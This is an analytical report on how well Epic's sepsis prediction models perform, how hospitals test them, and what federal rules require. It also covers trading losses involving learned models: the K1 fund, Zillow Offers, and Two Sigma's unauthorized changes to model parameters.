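Michigan's hospital is a large academic center whose patients are sicker than average, and its results may not hold elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues, a team from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University, therefore tested ESM v1 at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. They found that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

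The model did worst where hospitals needed it most. A likely reason is that people with cancer or several chronic diseases often have abnormal blood results and vital signs even without sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it.

The meta-analysis of Epic's tools combined the nine hospitals with two other studies, totaling 922,754 encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65, close to the Michigan result. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between the results to real differences between sites rather than chance. Samples this large make even small differences distinguishable from chance, so the 99.7% does not mean that the sites were wildly different. Still, a hospital could not assume it would get 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of ESM v1. The 0.47 matches the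 result of Kamran's strictest method, so some of that range reflects how researchers counted rather than where the patients were.

Michigan Medicine reports that the number of alerts jumped at 24 hospitals after the COVID-19 pandemic began, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients.

Harris Health, which runs two public hospitals in Houston, switched on ESM v1 in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Daniel Ostermayer and colleagues examined every adult visit to the two emergency departments in 2023. They again used a threshold of 6, applied the Sepsis-3 definition, and counted a patient as septic only if doctors had also ordered antibiotics and a blood culture.

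| | Michigan, 2018–2019 | Houston, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays or visits | 38,455 | 145,885 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 (7%) | 5,433 (4%) |
| Flagged | 6,971 (18%) | 7,183 (5%) |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 41.5% |
| Specificity | 83% | 96.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 31.4% |

Houston's figures look better on every measure, but they include alerts that came too late. Of the 2,253 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half got the alert after sepsis had set in, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Counting only the other half as detected lowers the sensitivity to about 21%.

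Ostermayer and colleagues put the sensitivity still lower, at 14.7%, for sepsis that began within six hours of an alert. That figure calls for some caution because it depends on 550 patients whom the alert flagged in time, while in the paper's timing analysis 1,126 patients had an alert six hours or less before sepsis. To calculate it, the researchers also counted 1,703 patients with sepsis as not having it because their alerts fell outside the six hours.

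The test may have overstated the model's accuracy for two reasons. The alerts were live, so a doctor who saw one might have ordered the antibiotics and blood culture that made the patient count as a case. The definition also required those orders, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected could not count as a miss. Most patients in Houston were Hispanic or Black. The researchers thought that differences between these patients and those in Epic's training data probably affected the results, but they did not report accuracy by group.

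### Whether the alerts helped or harmed patients

The best evidence in Epic's favor is a small randomized trial in one emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. ContagionLive's *Prospective real-world study finds Epic sepsis model speeds antibiotics* reports that 285 of the 598 patients had doctors and nurses who could see the model's warnings, while the other 313 received standard care. According to MetroHealth, the first group got antibiotics sooner and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital. Epic's director of nursing said the antibiotics came almost an hour faster.

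This is consistent with the Michigan results, because an alarm can miss most patients and still speed up treatment for those it flags. A doctor who already suspects an infection may act faster when a warning appears. But the measure "days alive and out of hospital" combines survival with length of stay, so an improvement does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. A trial of this size at one site could also easily overstate the benefit.

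Another study, covered in Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022), shows how a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Emergency patients who scored 6 or more waited 90.5 minutes for an antibiotic order, while those who scored lower waited 131.5. That 41-minute difference isn't evidence that the model saved time, because sicker patients score higher and doctors treat them faster anyway. The researchers concluded that the model had not shortened the wait. Epic has also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. An association of that size could have other causes, since hospitals that install an alarm are usually trying to improve their sepsis care in other ways too.

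*The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the Michigan study, stressed the importance of testing such models on outside patients. Epic later released a second version, but Houston was still using the first at the end of 2023.

None of the studies by Wong, Kamran, Lyons or Ostermayer and their colleagues counted deaths caused by missed alerts. The Michigan study could not have done so because it excluded stays in which staff might have received alerts, so nobody caring for the 1,709 patients was relying on the model to warn them. In Houston, where doctors saw the alerts, 3,180 patients with sepsis never had one, and the researchers could not determine how the timing of alerts affected recovery.

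## The replacement sepsis model and hospital checks, 2022 to 2026

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, ESM v2, in November 2022. Three groups of researchers published tests of it in 2026 and found that it distinguished septic patients from others fairly well, at least when they counted each hospital stay once. Most of its alerts were still false, and none of the groups measured whether it saved lives. Many hospitals were still running v1 at the time.

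### What Epic changed

ESM v1 multiplied each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and added up the results. ESM v2 is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions (is the pulse above 110? is the blood pressure low?) and ends in a number. Training fits one small tree, measures its errors, fits a second tree to those errors, and continues in the same way:

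score after tree *m* = score after tree *m* − 1 + *η* × correction from tree *m*

Here *η* is a small number that limits the influence of any one tree. The method is called gradient boosting. Because the questions in each tree follow one another, a fast pulse can count for more when the blood pressure is also low. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

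Epic trained v2 on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing records, and this change probably matters more than the use of decision trees. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspected an infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale. This is closer to what doctors mean by sepsis, but it still leaves out patients whose infection nobody suspected.

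Epic also lets each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, used about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Retraining should help the model account for differences between hospitals' patients. But hospitals with v2 therefore do not all have the same model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the others.

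### Four health systems, February 2026

The largest test took place at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues collected scores from 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) after each health system had retrained v2 and switched it on. V1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

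Sepsis developed in 7,401 of the encounters. The paper's text gives 221,695 encounters without sepsis, which is too many for the total number of encounters. The four columns of its table add up to 219,690 without sepsis, which is consistent with that total.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| With sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
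| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The researchers chose the 60% detection rate for v2 rather than measuring it. They found the score threshold that caught 60% of cases at each site, then measured how many false alarms came with it. V1 did worse on every measure at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at the same 60% detection rate, only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct.

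Some of v2's lead comes from a test that matched its training. The researchers tested both versions on the Sepsis-3 definition, which v2 had learned to predict, while v1 had learned from billing records at other hospitals. The improvement is still just as useful to a hospital choosing between the two, since it would face the same difference.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest positive predictive value, because so few of its patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest of both. At the 60% setting, v2 would have flagged about 51 patients a day at Michigan, about seven of whom later developed sepsis.

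The score needed to flag 60% of cases also varied widely between hospitals. Epic's suggested starting threshold for v2 is 25, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At Michigan, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. At Emory, it would have caught more than 60% but raised more false alarms. A hospital cannot know which result to expect until it checks the scores against its own records.

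Wong and colleagues suggest that v2 is better at spotting patients who arrive with an infection than those who develop one in hospital. About 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. Michigan and Oregon also treat more complicated patients, and v1 had also done worse at such hospitals.

### Whether v2 warns doctors early enough

V1 did no better than guessing when researchers excluded scores from after doctors had started to act. V2 did much better. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

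For the patients it correctly flagged, v2 gave a median warning of 1.9 hours before sepsis at Emory, 4.2 hours at MetroHealth and 7.3 hours at Michigan. The paper's table gives 10.3 hours for Oregon, but its text reports the same figure and range as the time from arrival to sepsis. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the Oregon figure is best ignored.

As in Houston, live alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was by prompting clinicians to place the orders that make a patient count as a case. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after v2 went live, which suggests this happened rarely. The two other 2026 tests are also reassuring, because both ran v2 without showing anyone the scores and got AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89.

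### The patients without a blood count

Epic found that V2's scores vary too much during the first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count, a routine test that includes a white blood cell count. It advises hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

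The 60% sensitivity applies only to the patients who remained after the exclusion. Of 1,000 Michigan patients with sepsis, the exclusion would remove 301, and v2 would flag 60% of the other 699, or about 419. Its sensitivity for all 1,000 would be 42%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

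No alarm could have given much warning for these patients, because they met the definition of sepsis almost as soon as they arrived. Nurses and doctors were also already assessing them. But up to three in ten sepsis cases may arise before v2 can produce a reliable score, so hospitals can't count on it to cover every patient from arrival. Faster blood counts would reduce that share, though hospitals differ in how quickly they can provide them.

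### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran v2 silently at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals from March to August 2024 and applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The definitions were Sepsis-3; SEP-1, which American hospitals use to report the quality of their sepsis care; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for public health statistics. The table shows alerts at a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

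| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Share of alerts correct | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model had its best AUROC under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but a larger share of its alerts was correct under Sepsis-3. SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, which lowers the share of correct alerts but not the AUROC.

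The overall AUROC of 0.89 also overstates how well v2 detects sepsis in patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. Telling a septic patient from someone with a sprained ankle is easy, so including these visits raises the AUROC. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. At the best-balanced threshold for that group, v2 flagged 36% of patients and caught 69% of sepsis cases, and about one in five of its alerts was correct.

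The model performed worse in units with sicker patients. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has worrying vital signs, so those signs are less useful for identifying who has sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognized sepsis. Their results for antibiotics and blood cultures support this, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. This cut-off may have left a different mix of patients, because another of their measures, which depends heavily on how common sepsis is, rose at the same time. The same cut-off made almost no difference at Michigan, Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth. The evidence that v2 can detect sepsis before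 doctors do is good overall, but the lactate result leaves some doubt.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, ran ESM v2 silently on 31,951 stays in 2024 without retraining it. The AUROCs in the first section, 0.86 measured by stay and 0.62 measured by score, come from that test.

A hypothetical patient shows how the two counts differ. A woman develops sepsis 30 hours after she arrives at the hospital. Her score passes the alert threshold at hour 20 and stays above it. Researchers who count by patient look at her highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and record a success. Those who count by prediction check at each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, so they count the alerts at hours 20 and 21 as false and those from hour 22 onward as correct.

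*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* argues that the first count favors the software. The typical Tufts patient without sepsis stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, and ten false alarms for one patient count as one. The second count also has problems, because its results depend on the choice of eight hours, and a nurse may not mind an alert that comes ten hours early.

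Other hospitals got higher AUROCs when they counted by prediction. Mass General Brigham got 0.84 with the same eight-hour limit, and the four-system study found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour limit. Those hospitals, unlike Tufts, had retrained v2, which may explain some of the gap, but the difference in method probably explains more. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, when scores also tend to be high, so a model's AUROC can rise simply because new arrivals score higher than patients on their third day. Tufts removed this effect by calculating an AUROC for each hour after admission, which compares patients at the same hour, and averaging the results.

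Among patients without sepsis at Tufts, v2 wrongly flagged about a third of those over 69 and under 1% of those younger than 34. But it caught only 35% of the sepsis cases in the younger group.

### Alerts that staff stop reading

Wong and colleagues reported that it takes 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within four hours, 21 to 35 for one that begins within 12 hours, and four to eight for one that begins at any time during the stay. Four to eight alerts per case would be acceptable for a list of patients to watch more closely, but 24 to 69 would be exhausting if each alert required a doctor to come to the bedside.

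Many hospitals therefore mute the alarm for some hours after it sounds. If staff close the alert for the woman in the example at hour 20 and the software mutes it for eight hours, the next alert comes at hour 28, two hours before sepsis. When the Tufts researchers added an eight-hour mute to their calculation, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The calculation somewhat overstates the harm of muting, because a nurse who checked the patient at hour 20 may still be watching her at hour 25. But if the nurse dismissed the first alert as false, the mute hides the correct ones that follow.

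Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026. The commentary attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model. Staff may have read alerts without acknowledging them, but with a rate this low, it is hard to believe that many alerts changed anyone's treatment.

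### Who still ran v1 in 2025

Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025, Epic counted 125 health care organizations using v1 and 78 using v2. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, v2 had reached 95 organizations with 731 hospitals by August. More than 100 organizations still used v1 then, four years after the Michigan test and nearly three years after v2 came out.

Epic's figures do not show why so many stayed with v1, but one plausible reason is the work involved in switching. To install v2, Mass General Brigham had to match each of the model's inputs to a field in its own records and then retrain the model. A small hospital may have no one who can do this. V1 came with fixed weights and needed no training. Dutta and colleagues think switching may improve predictions, and cite an emergency department where v2 had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for v1.

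### Two alarms that reported fewer deaths

Two sepsis alarms from university researchers have stronger evidence of helping patients. One is COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It labels a case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score when the patient is too unlike those in its training data. Its developers had earlier found that this labeling cut false alarms by 75%.

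*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths before and after two emergency departments switched on the COMPOSER model in December 2022.

| | Before (705 days) | After (145 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,065 | 1,152 |
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Deaths expected without COMPOSER | – | 11.4% |

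The headline result was a 17% drop in deaths, or 22 lives saved in five months. This compares the death rate of 9.5% after the launch with the 11.4% that a statistical model expected, rather than with the 10.3% of the earlier period. Measured against the earlier rate, the saving is about nine lives, which could easily be due to chance. The adjustment was reasonable because the months after the launch were mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen.

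An alarm can also change who counts as having sepsis. The two departments saw about 7.2 septic patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 after. If the extra patients were mild cases that doctors would previously have treated without a culture or a long course of antibiotics, they would lower the death rate without the alarm saving anyone. In the extreme case, where all the extra patients were mild cases and survived, the death rate among the rest would be 10.5%, about the same as before COMPOSER. Severity scores at the onset of sepsis were the same in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

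COMPOSER also appears to have changed how staff worked. Nurses received fewer than two alerts each per month and left only about 6% of them unanswered. In more than half of cases they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. The share of septic patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments was 53%, compared with an expected 48%.

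Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves many poor and uninsured patients. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other, a specialist center, may have been too ill for faster treatment to help. They also warn that staff may have been more careful because they knew someone was watching, and that few hospitals have the resources for the same preparation. San Diego began exploring the project two to three years before the launch. Doctors then reviewed the alerts in a silent trial, and afterwards the team checked the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks.

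The other alarm is TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. A study at five hospitals found lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. *When the algorithm passes the test* calls this a trial, but nobody assigned patients at random. Doctors may confirm alerts faster for patients with obvious, treatable infections, or on shifts when they have more time, and either would make the confirmed group do better even if the alert had no effect. COMPOSER's study covered fewer hospitals, but it avoids this particular problem because it counts every septic patient in each period, whatever the staff did with the alert.

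Randomized trials would settle more of this, but few researchers have run them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of emergency sepsis models measured what happened to patients or their treatment. One was a randomized trial in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group. The review credits only two of the three studies with significant benefits to patients. COMPOSER and TREWS both reported such benefits, so the Thai trial apparently did not. Boussina and colleagues mention an earlier randomized trial in which a different model reduced deaths, but that trial had only 142 patients.

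*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. If 14 of every 100 septic patients would die without alerts, a 19% reduction would lower that number to about 11. The result is encouraging for sepsis alerts in general, but it doesn't show that any particular product works, and other improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

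### How many hospitals test their models

Sixty-five percent of American hospitals used predictive models, according to a 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues that Healthcare Dive reported. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested it for bias. Most hospitals (79%) used models from the company that supplied their record software, and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals that had more money or belonged to a larger group were also more likely to test. Nong's team thought that other hospitals might not test because of the cost, a lack of technical staff, or a belief that nobody required it.

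A federal survey gives higher figures for 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and asked those hospitals how many of their models they had tested:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models tested for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Only some or a few | 17% | 11% |
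| All or most models tested for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Only some or a few | 29% | 17% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the "all or most" figures for 2023, so the two studies may differ less than their headline figures suggest. In 2024, another 15% of the hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. About one in five of all hospitals used predictive AI but could not say that they had tested most of it.

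These figures probably make testing look more thorough than it is. Only about half of the hospitals replied, usually through the head of information technology, and the answers do not show what a test involved. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated its sepsis model after calculating one AUROC over whole stays, a method that would have given v1 an excellent score. A more useful test would run the model silently for several months, as Mass General Brigham did, and count only the alerts that came before doctors acted.

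In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger groups. Fewer independent hospitals are therefore exposed to its mistakes, but those that adopt it are less likely to have staff who can check it.

### What federal rules require

Congress exempted some medical decision software from FDA review in 2016, if a doctor can independently check the reasons for its advice. In September 2022, the FDA said in guidance that the exemption does not cover software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. But guidance is not legally binding, and hospitals kept using sepsis models that came with their record systems. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, relaxing its approach to some software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

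A separate rule from the federal health IT office, in effect since January 2025, requires companies with certified record systems to tell customers how they built and tested the predictive models they supply. This information would have helped hospitals considering v1 in 2018, when they had little more than a range of AUROCs to judge it by. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping the requirement. President Trump had already rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, which the Association of Health Care Journalists notes halted some safety and transparency requirements for developers.

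Neither the FDA's guidance nor the disclosure rule makes a hospital test a model on its own patients before switching it on.

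## Trading losses from learned models and AI agents, 2017 to 2026

Knight's router and Citigroup's execution algorithm sent bad orders, but people had decided what to trade. From 2017, some firms let learned models decide instead, first for stock futures and then for houses. By 2026, ordinary investors could let a chatbot trade in their brokerage accounts. Several of these systems lost money although the software apparently worked as designed.

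A trading model can lose money without malfunctioning. A model that predicts the market's direction correctly on 55% of days, and wins or loses $1 million each time, earns $100,000 a day on average. It still loses on 45% of days, and about once a year it will lose on all five days of a week. A malfunctioning system does something its owners never intended, as Knight's router did when it kept buying. A malfunction can look much like a week of bad luck from outside, so telling them apart usually requires knowing how the system was supposed to work.

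### The K1 fund

In March 2017, the fund manager Raffaele Costa had lunch in Dubai with Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire, and told him about a hedge fund that would use AI to manage all its money. Costa's firm, Tyndaris, planned to trade on predictions from K1, a supercomputer system from the Austrian company 42.cx. K1 searched news and social media for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict the price of US stock futures. Costa showed Li simulations with double-digit returns, and Li wrote that the fund was "exactly my kind of thing". Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) used court filings to reconstruct the dispute that followed.

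Li put in $250 million of his own money and borrowed the rest from Citigroup, for a total of up to $2.5 billion. Trading began on 19 December 2017, and the plan was to reach about $5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. The account lost money in December and January. On some days K1 made no trades because it found no clear trend.

On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise and ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the index. The index fell instead, after figures showed that US inflation had risen faster than expected. When the loss reached 1.4%, the broker sold the futures under the fund's stop-loss, a preset limit meant to prevent a larger loss. Li lost $20.5 million, or about 8% of his own money, because borrowing had let him bet six times what he had put in. The index recovered within hours. Li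 withdrew his money that month, with total losses of about $22 million.

Li's lawyers called the stop-loss "crude and inappropriate". They had a reasonable point about fixed limits. If prices wander at random during the day, with no tendency to rise or fall, then roughly:

chance of hitting the stop-loss = 2 × Φ(−*s* / *σ*)

Here *s* is the distance to the stop-loss, *σ* is the standard deviation of the market's daily moves (a measure of their usual size), and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the given value. For a stop-loss of 1.4%:

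| Standard deviation of daily moves | Chance of hitting the stop-loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.0% | 16% |
| 1.5% | 35% |

US share prices were unusually calm in 2017 but swung widely in early February 2018, so a stop-loss that would hardly ever have triggered in 2017 could now trigger every few days. But the recovery on 14 February doesn't prove that a 1.4% stop-loss was wrong. A 3% stop-loss would have avoided that day's sale if the index never fell that far, but it would have risked $45 million on a day when prices kept falling.

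The two sides disagreed about whether K1 or people were supposed to set the stop-loss level. Li claimed Costa had told him that K1 would set it each day with its own "deep-learning capability", taking account of market volatility. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, said K1 was never designed to set stop-losses and only produced signals about investors' mood. However, Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), written by lawyers who had read both sides' pleadings, describes the strategy as including stop-losses set by K1.

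They also disagreed about how often K1 would trade. It made at most one trade each morning, whereas Li said he had expected it to choose the best moments throughout the day. Costa's lawyers replied that Costa had described this as a goal for later. Li's side also alleged that Costa had linked K1's technicians to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes said none of his advisers had worked on Deep Blue, though one had written a Soviet chess program in the 1960s. That adviser told Bloomberg he had given general advice but had not worked on K1.

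Tyndaris sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's company, MMWWVWM Limited, countersued for about $23 million, claiming that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. According to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), the case attracted attention as the first known lawsuit over investment losses from an autonomous system, but the two sides settled in May 2020, before a court ruled on their claims, including whether Costa had misled Li.

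The published accounts don't suggest that K1 malfunctioned on 14 February. It made one wrong prediction, and the stop-loss worked at the level someone had set. Other hedge funds that used AI in their main strategy also did poorly, returning less than half as much as the S&P 500 in the three years to 2018, according to index data that Insurance Journal cites. Li's stronger complaint was that what he bought was not what Costa had described.

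### Zillow Offers

Zillow, the American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. An owner who wanted to sell quickly could ask for a cash offer. Zillow would then buy the house, make light repairs and try to resell it within a few months. The offer depended on a forecast of the resale price:

offer = forecast resale price − repairs − holding and selling costs − margin

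In an invented example, the software forecasts that a house will sell for $400,000. Repairs will cost $10,000, holding and selling it will cost $22,000, and the company wants to make $8,000, so it offers $360,000. If the house sells for $380,000, 5% below the forecast, the company loses $12,000 instead of making $8,000.

Even forecasts that are right on average can lose money, because sellers choose which offers to take. Suppose two houses will each resell for $400,000, but the software forecasts $420,000 for one and $380,000 for the other, so the company offers $380,000 and $340,000. If both owners accept, the company loses $12,000 on the first house after costs and makes $28,000 on the second, averaging the planned $8,000. But the second owner may well know that the house is worth more and refuse, leaving the company with only the house it overpaid for.

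In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 3,805 homes. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032, just as the rapid rise in American house prices was slowing. It stopped making new offers in October, blaming a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each of the roughly 9,800 homes it owned at the end of September. This was an estimate, and the final loss on each home depended on its sale. Zillow reported a loss of $881 million for its home-buying and selling business in all of 2021, including staff, interest and other costs.

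The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". The pandemic had made prices unusually hard to predict, and a company holding thousands of houses would lose money on many of them at once if its forecasts were too high.

That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had also deliberately raised offers because Zillow was buying too few homes and falling behind its rival Opendoor. Staff called the effort Project Ketchup. Shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit, which Zillow contested. If the allegations are true, a perfect forecast would not have prevented the loss. Adding $20,000 to the $360,000 offer in the first example turns an $8,000 profit into a $12,000 loss, just as the 5% forecasting error did.

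Determining which explanation matters more would require Zillow's records of what the software forecast for each house, what the company offered and what the house sold for. Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow in the same quarter without a write-down comparable to Zillow's, which suggests that the market was not the only problem. But a year later, when house prices in many cities were falling, Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter. Both explanations are probably partly true, because buying two and a half times as many homes in a quarter would have multiplied the cost of any forecasting error.

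### Two Sigma's altered models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, manages more than $60 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), and relies on computer models to predict share prices and decide what its funds trade. The models and code mostly worked, but staff could change the models without permission, and this caused the trouble.

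Two Sigma kept its models' parameters, the settings that affect their predictions, in a database. According to the SEC's order, quoted in Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, one purpose of these parameters was to remove redundancy. Without this, two models that had detected the same pattern could lead the firm to buy or sell more of a share than it wanted.

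A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Model A and model B each predict that a share will rise by 2%, but B relies on much of the same information as A. The firm therefore subtracts part of A's forecast from B's before adding the two together:

combined forecast = *A* + (*B* − *k* × *A*)

Changing *k* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the combined forecast from 2.4% to 3.6%. A fund that buys $10 million of the share for each percentage point of the forecast will then buy $36 million instead of $24 million. If the share falls or rises by 5%, the fund loses or gains $1.8 million instead of $1.2 million.

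No engineer would find a bug in the code, and neither model has become less accurate. The order is larger than anyone at the firm had approved, but far too ordinary for a pre-trade limit to block.

In early 2019, Two Sigma employees warned senior managers about access to the database. Several people, including one of the firm's founders, proposed solutions, but they could not agree on which to adopt. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this". The firm first acted that June, after an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models.

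By then, another employee had been changing parameters deliberately. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints* reports that he made dozens of unauthorized changes between 2021 and 2023, affecting 14 models in live trading. Some clients lost about $165 million as a result, while others gained more than $400 million. The SEC (2025) found that Two Sigma did not address the weaknesses until August 2023, so whatever it did in June 2022 had not fixed them.

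Clients as a group had a net gain of about $235 million. That doesn't excuse the changes, because Two Sigma owed a duty to each client, and the clients who gained were not the ones who lost. The net gain does help explain how the problem could last, since staff watching only the firm's total profits would have seen results that looked fine or better than expected.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the investigation and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also covered a separate breach, in which the firm made departing employees state that they had not filed complaints with any government agency. This could have exposed or discouraged whistleblowers.

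### Controlling changes to parameters

Two Sigma needed a check on changes to the numbers in its models, whereas a check of the servers would have caught Knight's incomplete installation. Firms often test a new model carefully before release but treat later adjustments as routine, although changing one number can alter a model's trades as much as rewriting the model would.

In a basic system of control, the modeler proposes a new value and explains why. Someone else tests it on past data, checking the size of the trades as well as the profit, and approves or rejects it. Only a separate release program can write the approved value to the live database. Each night, another program compares the live values with the approved ones and reports any difference. At Two Sigma, this nightly check would have exposed an unauthorized change within a day, even if the modeler still had access to the database.

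The reviewer has to come from outside the modeler's team. The law firm Carlton Fields notes that the 14 altered models belonged to the employee who changed them or to people who reported directly to him, so approval from his own team might have been a weak check. The firm also points out that pay can give employees a reason to tamper, since a modeler whose bonus depends on a model's results has an interest in giving its forecasts more weight.

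Such controls slow research, and modelers may need to adjust many settings in a fast-moving market. A firm can allow small changes within a tested range and require approval for the rest. Many small changes can still add up, so the nightly comparison should use the last approved value rather than the previous day's.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

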